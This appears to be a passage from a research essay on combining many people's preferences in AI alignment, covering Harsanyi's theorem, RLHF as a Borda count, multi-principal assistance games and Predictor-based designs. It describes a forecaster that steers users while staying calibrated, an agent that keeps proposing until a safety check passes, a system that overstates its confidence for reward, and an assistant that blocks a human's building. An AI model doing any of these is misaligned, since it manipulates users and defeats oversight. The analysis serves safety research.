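Dropping one of Arrow's conditions can make a consistent group ranking possible. Suppose three people have to agree on a room temperature, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite. Majority voting then never produces a cycle, and the middle favourite wins. List and colleagues (2013) found evidence that discussion in Deliberative Polls sometimes brought people's preferences closer to this pattern, so a group might acquire a consistent ranking by talking. Other rules give up the independence condition, or let people grade the options instead of only ranking them. Arrow called his conditions "value judgments", so deciding which to give up is also a value judgement.

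A rule could also use how strongly people want things. Amartya Sen showed that measuring each person's strength of preference separately does not avoid the impossibility. The rule must also compare strengths between people.

### Weights that preferences do not supply

John Harsanyi proved a more encouraging theorem in 1955. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a version with three conditions. Each person's choices between gambles, and the group's, satisfy the axioms of expected utility. If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group, and if someone also strictly prefers it, the group does too. Finally, for each person there are two gambles that only that person cares to choose between. The group's utility for any gamble $p$ must then be

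$$v_0(p)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,v_i(p)+c,$$

where $v_i$ is person $i$'s utility function, every weight $w_i$ is positive, and $c$ is a constant. Once someone has fixed the utility functions, including the group's, the weights are unique.

The theorem assumes that a group preference already exists and describes its form. It doesn't determine what the team's objective is, because every set of positive weights gives a group preference that meets the conditions. To see how much the weights matter, suppose the assistant has also found a slow coach that everyone dislikes but can tolerate, and that it knows the following utilities, with each person's best option set at 10 and worst at 0.

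| Option | Maya | Omar | Lena | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Plane | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Video call | 0 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| Coach | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

With equal weights, the plane wins. Doubling Maya's weight makes the train win by 25 to 22, and doubling Lena's instead makes the video call win with 24. The assistant has a perfect posterior over every person's θ, but which option it should book still depends on how it weights them.

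Karni and Weymark add an axiom that sets the weights. They measure the strength of a preference by probabilities. Maya is indifferent between the plane and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the train and a 40 per cent chance of the call, so her preference for the plane over the call has strength 0.6. Under their axiom, the group should be indifferent between two gambles when only two people disagree about them and their preferences are equally strong. This gives everyone equal weight when preferences are measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Karni and Weymark call using this scale to compare people a normative judgement, and accept that it treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not.

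Harsanyi thought such comparisons could be factual. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008), he imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and asking which friend would enjoy it most. He proposes that one set of psychological laws, $V$, determines everyone's utility:

$$U_i(A_i)=V(A_i,R_i).$$

Here $A_i$ is the person's situation, and $R_i$ lists the characteristics the person has from genes, education and experience. We know little about $V$ and will make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures, but a mistaken comparison can still be meaningful. This applies the hidden-facts view to differences between people, and it is plausible for ordinary pleasures and misfortunes. Harsanyi is less confident about people who claim to love very esoteric abstract art.

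Suppose a world model learned $V$ and showed that the numbers in the table are comparable. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total, would book the plane. Someone who wants the worst-off person to do as well as possible would book the coach, even though a majority prefers each of the other options to it. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on the goals of a future AI, argues that the intuition for adding an equality term is untrustworthy and should yield to the axioms. An egalitarian could reply that the intuition is more certain than the axioms, and better measurements of Lena's disappointment would not settle that dispute.

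Mononen shows in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that one can often separate weights from utilities if preferences depart from expected utility theory. That would help reveal the weights implicit in a group's preference, but only once the group has a preference to study.

### One reward fitted to many people

Developers of chatbots already combine many people's preferences, though often without saying so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards. The usual reward model assumes

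$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}},$$

which is the Boltzmann rule for two options. There is one latent reward $r$ for everybody, so the model treats disagreement as noise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this works well where people largely agree, but that when they really disagree, fitting the model also combines their preferences into one.

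Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how it combines them. They call anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input "hidden context", which includes who is answering. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the fitted reward ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats another:

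$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}P(a\text{ beats }b).$$

This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which voters rank the candidates and each place in a ranking earns a fixed number of points. So the latent reward that best fits a group's answers is the result of an election under this rule.

In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its users, most of whom come from high-income families. These users prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need it.

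Suppose 80 per cent of users have high incomes. Reading about the grant lowers each one's utility by 1 and raises everyone else's by 20, so mentioning it raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. But 80 per cent of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the fitted reward for leaving it out is higher by ln 4 (about 1.39). If the information raised low-income students' utility by only 2, mentioning it would lower average utility by 0.4, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank options by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also warn that giving full weight to the strongest preferences could be dangerous, since a small group may have extreme ones.

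One test of the theory used artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. Options from 0.8 upwards were worth twice their number to half the people and nothing to the rest, so each option's average utility still equalled its number. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count. The option numbered 1 has the highest average utility but a Borda count of 0.55, which is lower than the 0.6 for the option that everyone values at 0.5.

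They then trained reward models on a real dataset in which people had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 52.4 per cent of the time. A model trained only on harmlessness did so 3.7 per cent of the time but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on both preferred the harmful answer 25.1 per cent of the time.

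Siththaranjan and colleagues' alternative estimates a distribution of values for each answer, which shows where people or criteria disagree. Scoring each answer by a value near the bottom of its distribution reduced one version's preference for harmful answers from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent, without making it worse at judging helpfulness. They tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them. Still, this is good evidence that a latent-variable model can represent disagreement instead of averaging it away. However, the designers chose the rule of scoring answers by their low values rather than inferring it from the data.

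The Borda count also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose three of five colleagues prefer the train to a morning flight, and two prefer the flight. The airline then adds a second flight that everyone likes slightly less than the first. With two points for first place and one for second, the train gets 6 points and the morning flight gets 7, so adding the second flight makes the morning flight win. Halpern and colleagues note that chatbots' answers often include many such near-copies. They also note that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward, to remove noise. The fitted reward then ranks options by how many majority contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. In this example, removing the noise changes the winner back to the train.

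Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that fitting one reward to a varied population constructs a "mythical user", and they ask how much average utility real users could lose. Suppose each person makes only one comparison, and would choose an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 more than 99 per cent of the time. Their formula then implies that no method can guarantee more than about 40 per cent of the best possible average utility, however many people take part. This is a worst-case limit, and some methods come much closer to it than the standard method does. Gölz and colleagues put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and judge methods by the average, so they have already decided how to compare one person's utility with another's.

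*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) want developers to choose that rule openly, along with whose feedback to collect and what kind. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) makes the chosen rule easier to apply by showing that, in one common setting, maximizing total welfare is a linear optimization problem. It applies its method to people's real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. The method also accepts other social objectives, so someone has to pick one. The choice matters because the behaviour of such methods depends strongly on the welfare function,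 according to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026).

### Assistance games with several people

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend the assistance game to $N$ people with different reward functions. Each person demonstrates a course of action, and the robot then looks for the course $\tau$ that maximizes

$$W\big(R_1(\tau),\dots,R_N(\tau)\big).$$

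The function $W$ combines the individual rewards. It could be their sum, which Fickinger and colleagues use, or the lowest of them. The designers have to specify $W$ because no one's behaviour reveals it.

In the original game, the human had an incentive to teach the machine θ. Here each person wants a high reward for themselves, while the machine's objective is $W$. Suppose the assistant adds up the utilities that Maya and her colleagues report. If all three are honest, it books the plane. If Maya claims that the plane is worth 0 to her instead of 6, the plane's total falls to 10 and she gets the train. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that people can manipulate any such procedure unless it restricts the outcome to two options, leaves the choice to one person, or picks at random between procedures like these. Fickinger and colleagues wrote an algorithm that quickly finds the best way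 to mislead a common type of learning system.

They propose learning from actions that have consequences for the people who take them. If Maya has to travel by plane herself to show that she likes flying, pretending to like it means taking a flight she would rather avoid. When people care enough about these consequences compared with what the robot does later, acting honestly is always their best strategy. In a simple vote among three people on three options, even a modest stake in the consequences reduced the share of preferences open to manipulation from a third to a ninth.

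This makes individual objectives harder to infer. The same report from Maya is evidence for different values of θ depending on whether the assistant adds up utilities or protects the worst-off person. The choice model must therefore include $W$, so the designers can't infer what everyone wants before deciding how to combine it. A modeller can handle this in much the same way as in the single-person game, where the human's behaviour depended on what the machine would do.

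### Where a shared objective could come from

Coherent extrapolated volition offers one way to make the group's objective a fact. Yudkowsky's proposal includes people having "grown up farther together", which might bring their wishes closer. If everyone's utility function after reflection were the same function $v$, then

$$\sum_i w_i\,v(p)=\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)v(p),$$

and every set of positive weights would rank the options alike. Given a way of reflecting, the objective would then be there to discover. But people may learn everything relevant and still want different things. Omar may want the plane because it gets him home to his children, and Lena may want the call because it keeps her at home with hers. To agree, they would have to converge on how to share the burden as well as on the facts.

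*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the search for a "hidden goal for humanity". *Societal and technological progress* (2025) traces that search to a habit of treating disagreements as mistakes that a clearer view would correct. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI should help people flourish, but does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint. None of this proves that people would still disagree after reflection, but nobody has good evidence that they would agree.

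Partial agreement may be enough for some purposes. *Position* (2026) proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because achieving almost any set of goals requires them. A machine following extrapolated volition would deceive people if it concluded that an idealized humanity would approve, but this standard would forbid it. The proposal leaves room for different values above the minimum.

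A moral realist doesn't need people's wishes to converge. If it is true that everyone's well-being counts equally, or that the worst-off come first, then the right weights are a fact that all three travellers might get wrong. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, replies that in practice we can align an AI only with people's beliefs about value, whether or not values exist independently of those beliefs. Because people hold many reasonable but conflicting beliefs, Gabriel thinks the task is to find a fair way to choose principles for AI, rather than to identify the true moral theory and build it in.

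This answer has force even if realism is correct. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines the worry that an AI's rules can subject its users to standards they don't share. It argues that whoever sets such rules could in principle be coercing users, but that whether they are depends on the circumstances. A company might be correct about morality and still have no right to impose its view on everyone who uses its software.

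Stakeholders could instead bargain. In John Nash's solution, the parties choose the outcome with the largest product of their gains over what they would get without a deal. If Maya, Omar and Lena would each get 0 without a deal, the coach has a product of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the other options have a product of 0. Like the imaginary parliament, this method needs no common scale, but the result depends on what happens if talks fail. If the company would then put them all on the plane, Omar would have no reason to accept anything else, because the plane is his favourite. Bargaining therefore avoids the choice of weights but relies on a starting point that may be unfair.

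### Predicting what a fair procedure would decide

A reductionist could also argue that the outcome of any procedure people regard as legitimate is a fact about them and their institutions, and that a good enough world model could predict it, just as it could predict what Maya would conclude after a weekend of reading. The model would have to cover what people want, what they learn from each other and how they vote. For Maya's team, the assistant knows every θ, so it can predict each result with certainty if everyone answers honestly.

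| Procedure | Decision |
|---|---|
| Choose the highest sum of utilities | Plane |
| Do the best for whoever is worst off | Coach |
| Vote on train or plane, then on the winner or the video call | Video call |
| Vote on plane or video call, then on the winner or the train | Train |

All four predictions are correct, and each leads to a different booking. The two votes use the same ballots and differ only in their order, so whoever sets the agenda decides the outcome.

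Voting on the procedure would produce the same majority cycle as before if the team ranked the three procedures by their results. Maya would favour the one that leads to the train, Omar the one that leads to the plane and Lena the one that leads to the call. They might do better to choose a procedure before knowing which trips it would apply to, since none of them could then tell whom it would favour. Deciding that they should choose this way is again a judgement about fairness.

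Prediction is more useful when people have already accepted a procedure. If Maya's company has a travel committee whose decisions all three accept, the assistant can reasonably book what it expects the committee to approve, and ask the committee when unsure. The designers have still supplied the bridge principle that the committee's decisions count, but few people in the company would object to it. No such committee exists for a system that affects most of the world. Gabriel asks whether the relevant beliefs are those of one person, one society or everyone, and what gives anyone the right to decide.

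Even a perfect forecast of an accepted procedure's result may not have the procedure's authority. Pollsters who predict an election correctly do not put the winner in office, and voters would object if officials cancelled the vote because the result was certain. Lena could accept losing a vote in which she had argued her case, and still object to losing one that the assistant had only predicted.

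## What still differs if the reduction is granted

If a world model can represent everything there is to know about what people want, an assistance-game machine and a Scientist AI could have the same posterior. The first would act on it and the second would report it, but that would not be their only difference. Acting brings further differences, and designers also train the two systems differently, whether or not either one acts. There is still good evidence that they differ only in acting or reporting, since a short program can turn a reporting system into an acting one.

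### Turning a Predictor into an assistant

Imagine a program that asks a Predictor how likely each of Maya's possible objectives is, given her travel history $h_t$. The program also has a list of tickets and a function $R$ that gives the worth of each ticket under each objective. It books

$$a_t=\arg\max_a \sum_\theta Q(\theta\mid h_t)\,R(s_t,a;\theta),$$

where $Q$ is the Predictor's probability. After Maya's train ride, with the right ticket worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the train scores 0.776 and the plane 0.224, so the program books the train. It adds the booking and Maya's reaction to the history, and asks again before her next trip. If Maya follows a fixed policy, this is how an assistance-game machine behaves when it plans one trip at a time. Longer plans also need forecasts of later steps, which a Predictor can supply.

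The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so the program has to send it the whole history each time. The program must also mark which bookings it made itself. Suppose Maya forms a fresh belief about strikes before each trip, and the program records a train ticket it booked as another of her choices. The probability that she wants low emissions would then rise from 0.776 to about 0.92, although she had done nothing. The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues avoids a similar mistake by having the Predictor treat its released answers as interventions, which can change its forecasts of the future but not its beliefs about the past.

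In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of conversion as a risk. A user could build an agent, perhaps without meaning to, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. They argue that an AI could escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and ways of affecting the world. The Predictor has the intelligence, and the program supplies the rest. Their 2026 guarantees do not cover agents built on the Predictor. Yudkowsky's argument about fully updated deference applies to the converted system as it does to any other machine that acts on a posterior over objectives.

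The conversion therefore supports the claim well. The program adds a list of actions, a loop and a reward function. The reward function contains a bridge principle and a common scale, which the designers of an assistance game must also choose.

### A network that predicts and a search that acts

The Minecraft assistant built by Laidlaw and colleagues is close to a working example. The game takes place on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, where each location holds one of ten block types, including air. A player can move, place a block or break one, which gives more than 20,000 possible actions, though only a few are usually valid. The human can see the house they are supposed to build, but the assistant can't. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal and lose a point for each incorrect one.

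One neural network takes the history of play and produces four outputs. It predicts which block belongs at each location in the finished house and what the human will do next. It also suggests actions for the assistant and estimates future reward. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, then tries out sequences of actions. At each imagined step, it samples a human action from the network's prediction and estimates the reward as

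$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R)=\sum_{\theta}R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta\mid h'),$$

where $\hat p$ is the network's posterior over houses and $h'$ is the history after that step. The search averages over houses as the booking program averages over Maya's objectives.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this design with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns to act from the reward alone. PPO has to learn to predict the house and help build it at the same time. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Its best version built only 7 per cent of the house, compared with 27 per cent for AssistanceZero. Together, the simulated human and AssistanceZero finished 80 per cent of the house, up from 71 per cent when the human worked alone.

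A network trained to predict the human's next action without seeing the goal took the actions it was most confident about, much as autocomplete does for programmers. It saved a different simulated human only about 5 of 245 actions, whereas AssistanceZero saved 66. Further training the network to imitate an expert human assistant did not help. Predicting what people will do next and doing it for them seems to help them much less than acting on a posterior over what they want.

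In the human study, 16 people each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0.

These results show that one system can infer a goal with one part and act on it with another, although the parts did not stay separate. After training, the assistant did just as well without the search, because the network had learned to suggest the actions that the search would choose. The assistant therefore no longer needed to average explicitly over possible houses before each move. The network had also learned to predict goals by training on simulated games in which the training program knew the true house. Nobody can give a Predictor such labels for what Maya wants,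 so AssistanceZero is better evidence that a machine can act on a posterior over objectives than that it can get an accurate one for real people.

### Choosing what to learn

An assistant can decide what to ask Maya, but somebody else has to decide that for a Predictor. A Predictor trains on a fixed dataset, but it can still take Maya's latest answer into account if someone includes it in the query. Bengio and colleagues also allow the results of using the Predictor to enter a larger dataset for a later training run.

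A Predictor can help with that decision. Bengio and colleagues propose using one to suggest scientific experiments for people to carry out, favouring those with a high expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the result would reduce uncertainty. The same calculation can be used to compare questions for Maya. With a posterior of 0.776 for low emissions, the uncertainty about her objective is about 0.77 bits. Asking her in the anonymous survey would remove about 0.53 bits on average, while asking in the staff survey would remove about 0.17.

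An assistance-game machine instead weighs the burden of asking against how much the answer would improve the booking. If no answer could change which ticket is best, it has no reason to ask, even if the answer would be very informative. This difference arises because asking is an action, and the machine judges it by the same reward as any other action.

The ability to act can also change what a system learns about causes. An assistant could run its own randomized trial of the company's report on emissions. A Predictor could learn as much from a record of that trial, but only if someone had run it.

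### People who know that a machine is learning

Maya may also behave differently if she knows that a machine is learning from her. Laidlaw and colleagues found slight evidence of this in the recordings of five people they used to build their simulated humans. A model trained on people building with a helper predicted such play slightly better than one trained on people building alone, while the second model was slightly better at predicting solo play. However, the helper in these recordings was another person, not a machine.

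*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows how large the effect could be in theory. In its example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The human places the third block and the robot the fourth. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns a point, and each misplaced one loses a point.

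Suppose the robot gives the low shape a prior probability of 0.2. A human who ignores the robot and wants the low shape will place a block at the side. One who wants the tall shape is equally likely to place it at the side or on top. If the robot sees a side block, its posterior for the low shape is

$$\frac{0.2\times1}{0.2\times1+0.8\times0.5}=\frac13.$$

The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes it. If the human had placed a block on top, the robot would have added one at the side, again completing the tall shape. A human who wants the low shape therefore cannot get it. The same happens for any prior below one third, however reliable the robot assumes the human to be.

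Now suppose the human anticipates how this robot will respond. The robot usually takes whichever action it thinks is better, but it sometimes slips, especially when the two seem nearly equal. After a block on top, it is sure about the tall shape and rarely slips. After a side block it is less sure and slips more often. With one setting for the robot's reliability, the human can expect these rewards:

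| The human wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to place the block on top, so a side block signals the low shape. A second robot that expects people to reason this way, and to choose the better move reliably, becomes certain of the low shape after seeing a side block. The prior and the human's move are the same as before, but the posterior for the low shape is 1 instead of 1/3. The paper calls the human's behaviour pedagogic and the robot's interpretation pragmatic.

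The paper proves that one round of this reasoning leads to the best possible joint play if each goal has its own signal and signalling costs the human nothing. An algorithm can check these conditions in time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the numbers of human and robot actions. But the experiments used only this two-shape example and simulated people. If a real person doesn't signal, the pragmatic robot can do worse than the literal one. With the prior of 0.2, and robots that no longer slip, they complete the wrong shape this often:

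| Robot | Human ignores the robot | Human signals |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 20% | 20% |
| Pragmatic | 40% | 0% |

The paper's reply to this worry is that a pragmatic robot gives people more control. Someone who wanted the tall shape and got the low one from the pragmatic robot can learn to place a block on top next time, but someone who wants the low shape cannot get it from the literal robot. This is a good argument when people repeat a task, but a weaker one when they do it only once.

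A Predictor would need to know about the robot's policy to interpret the side block correctly, but that policy is one more fact about the world. People can also signal to a Predictor that doesn't act itself. If Maya's company booked tickets from a Predictor's reports, she would have the same reason to choose her words carefully as if the Predictor booked them, because somebody would act on the inference in either case. Acting does give an assistance-game machine an advantage, because it can choose a policy that makes it easier to teach.

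### When to act on a posterior

Two assistants with the same posterior can make different bookings. One that maximizes expected value books Maya the train, which has a 77.6 per cent chance of being the right ticket. Another might block any ticket with more than a 5 per cent chance of being unwanted. That chance is 22.4 per cent for the train and 77.6 per cent for the plane, so this assistant would block both. If Maya then said in the anonymous survey that she wanted low emissions, the train's chance of being unwanted would drop to about 1.5 per cent and the assistant could book it.

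The two rules can give the same answer for particular stakes. If the right ticket is worth 1, no ticket 0 and the wrong ticket −19, booking a ticket that is right with probability $p$ has an expected value of $p-19(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.95. But if Maya has to reach her daughter in hospital, either ticket is much better than none. An assistant that maximizes expected value would then book the train at once, while the 5 per cent rule would still block both tickets. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guardrail assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and that cases where doing nothing is risky need separate analysis.

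A threshold doesn't require anyone to weigh speed against emissions, only to define "unwanted". But it treats a ticket Maya would mildly dislike the same as one that would terrify her. Small risks can also add up. If each of a hundred bookings has an independent 4 per cent chance of being unwanted, all of them pass the threshold, but there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one is unwanted. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the total risk from using the system, and suggest dividing it among individual answers.

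An agent that maximizes expected value tends to choose actions whose value its model overestimates. Bengio and colleagues call these overestimates "false treasures". Suppose an assistant compares 1,000 equally good itineraries, and the errors in its value estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 euros. On average, it will overestimate the value of the itinerary it picks by about 65 euros. A threshold check does not remove this problem if the agent can keep proposing bookings until one passes. If the check wrongly passes one bad booking in a hundred, independently each time, an agent that proposes a hundred bad bookings has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

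A system needs a decision rule only because something will act on its posterior, and neither design determines which rule to use. A designer could put a threshold on AssistanceZero's posterior over houses, or use a Predictor's probabilities to maximize expected value.

### What training rewards

A system that only reports can still influence what people do. Suppose Maya sees a forecast of her next booking and tends to follow it. If the forecast gives the train a probability between 25 and 75 per cent, her chance of taking it equals that probability, so any forecast in this range is accurate. A Predictor could therefore forecast 75 per cent every time and turn her into a regular train traveller while remaining perfectly calibrated.

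Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts to the code around the Predictor, and that code must follow explicit rules that people can audit. Another option, from their 2025 paper, is to ask the Predictor what would happen if its forecast had no effect. They also require that training never reward a Predictor for what happens after somebody uses its answers, which they call consequence-invariant training. The same rule applies to choosing between saved versions of the network.

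The formal definition considers ways of swapping possible futures that are equally likely under the prior, while leaving the past unchanged. If a swap σ turns each statement into its counterpart, a consequence-invariant Predictor satisfies

$$Q(y\mid x)=Q(\sigma y\mid\sigma x)$$

for every such swap. The exact posterior meets this condition, and the training process has to treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. If trains and planes were perfectly interchangeable, the Predictor would have to give each a probability of 50 per cent, so it could not favour the train.

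Real trains and planes are not interchangeable, and the condition does not restrict forecasts where the past already distinguishes two futures. Bengio and colleagues illustrate another limitation with a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by one, with chances that depend on the forecast. Swapping up and down prevents an invariant Predictor from steering the number to 10 from both sides, but it could still steer the number towards 0, which the swap leaves in place. They also say that consequence-invariant training is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. The training removes a direct incentive to steer people, which is valuable, but it doesn't guarantee that a Predictor has no influence on them.

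Laidlaw and colleagues trained AssistanceZero partly on outcomes. The two outputs that predict the house and the human's actions learn from how accurate they are, while the two that guide the assistant's actions learn from rewards and from a search for actions that maximize them. All four learn from games that the assistant's actions have shaped. Small changes to such a reward can create bad incentives. When they tried rewarding the PPO assistant only for blocks it placed, Laidlaw and colleagues warned that it might learn to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

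Whether training rewards outcomes is independent of whether the finished system acts, so there are four combinations:

| | Reports | Acts |
|---|---|---|
| Training ignores outcomes | A Predictor that answers questions | A Predictor inside the booking program |
| Training rewards outcomes | A forecaster rewarded for its long-term accuracy | AssistanceZero |

The forecaster never books anything, but it could improve its long-term accuracy by making people more predictable, as Bengio and colleagues point out. The booking program pursues a goal even though nobody trained its Predictor to achieve one. People can read that goal in the reward function, so it is easier to inspect than a goal a network picked up in training, though the function may still be wrong.

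This difference also affects whether Maya can trust a reported posterior. Suppose training rewards a system whenever she ends up with a ticket she likes, and she tends to ignore recommendations made with less than 90 per cent confidence. The system could get more reward by reporting 0.95 than by reporting its actual estimate of 0.776. Consequence-invariant training does not reward a Predictor for overstating its confidence in this way, even if a program then uses its answer to book the ticket.
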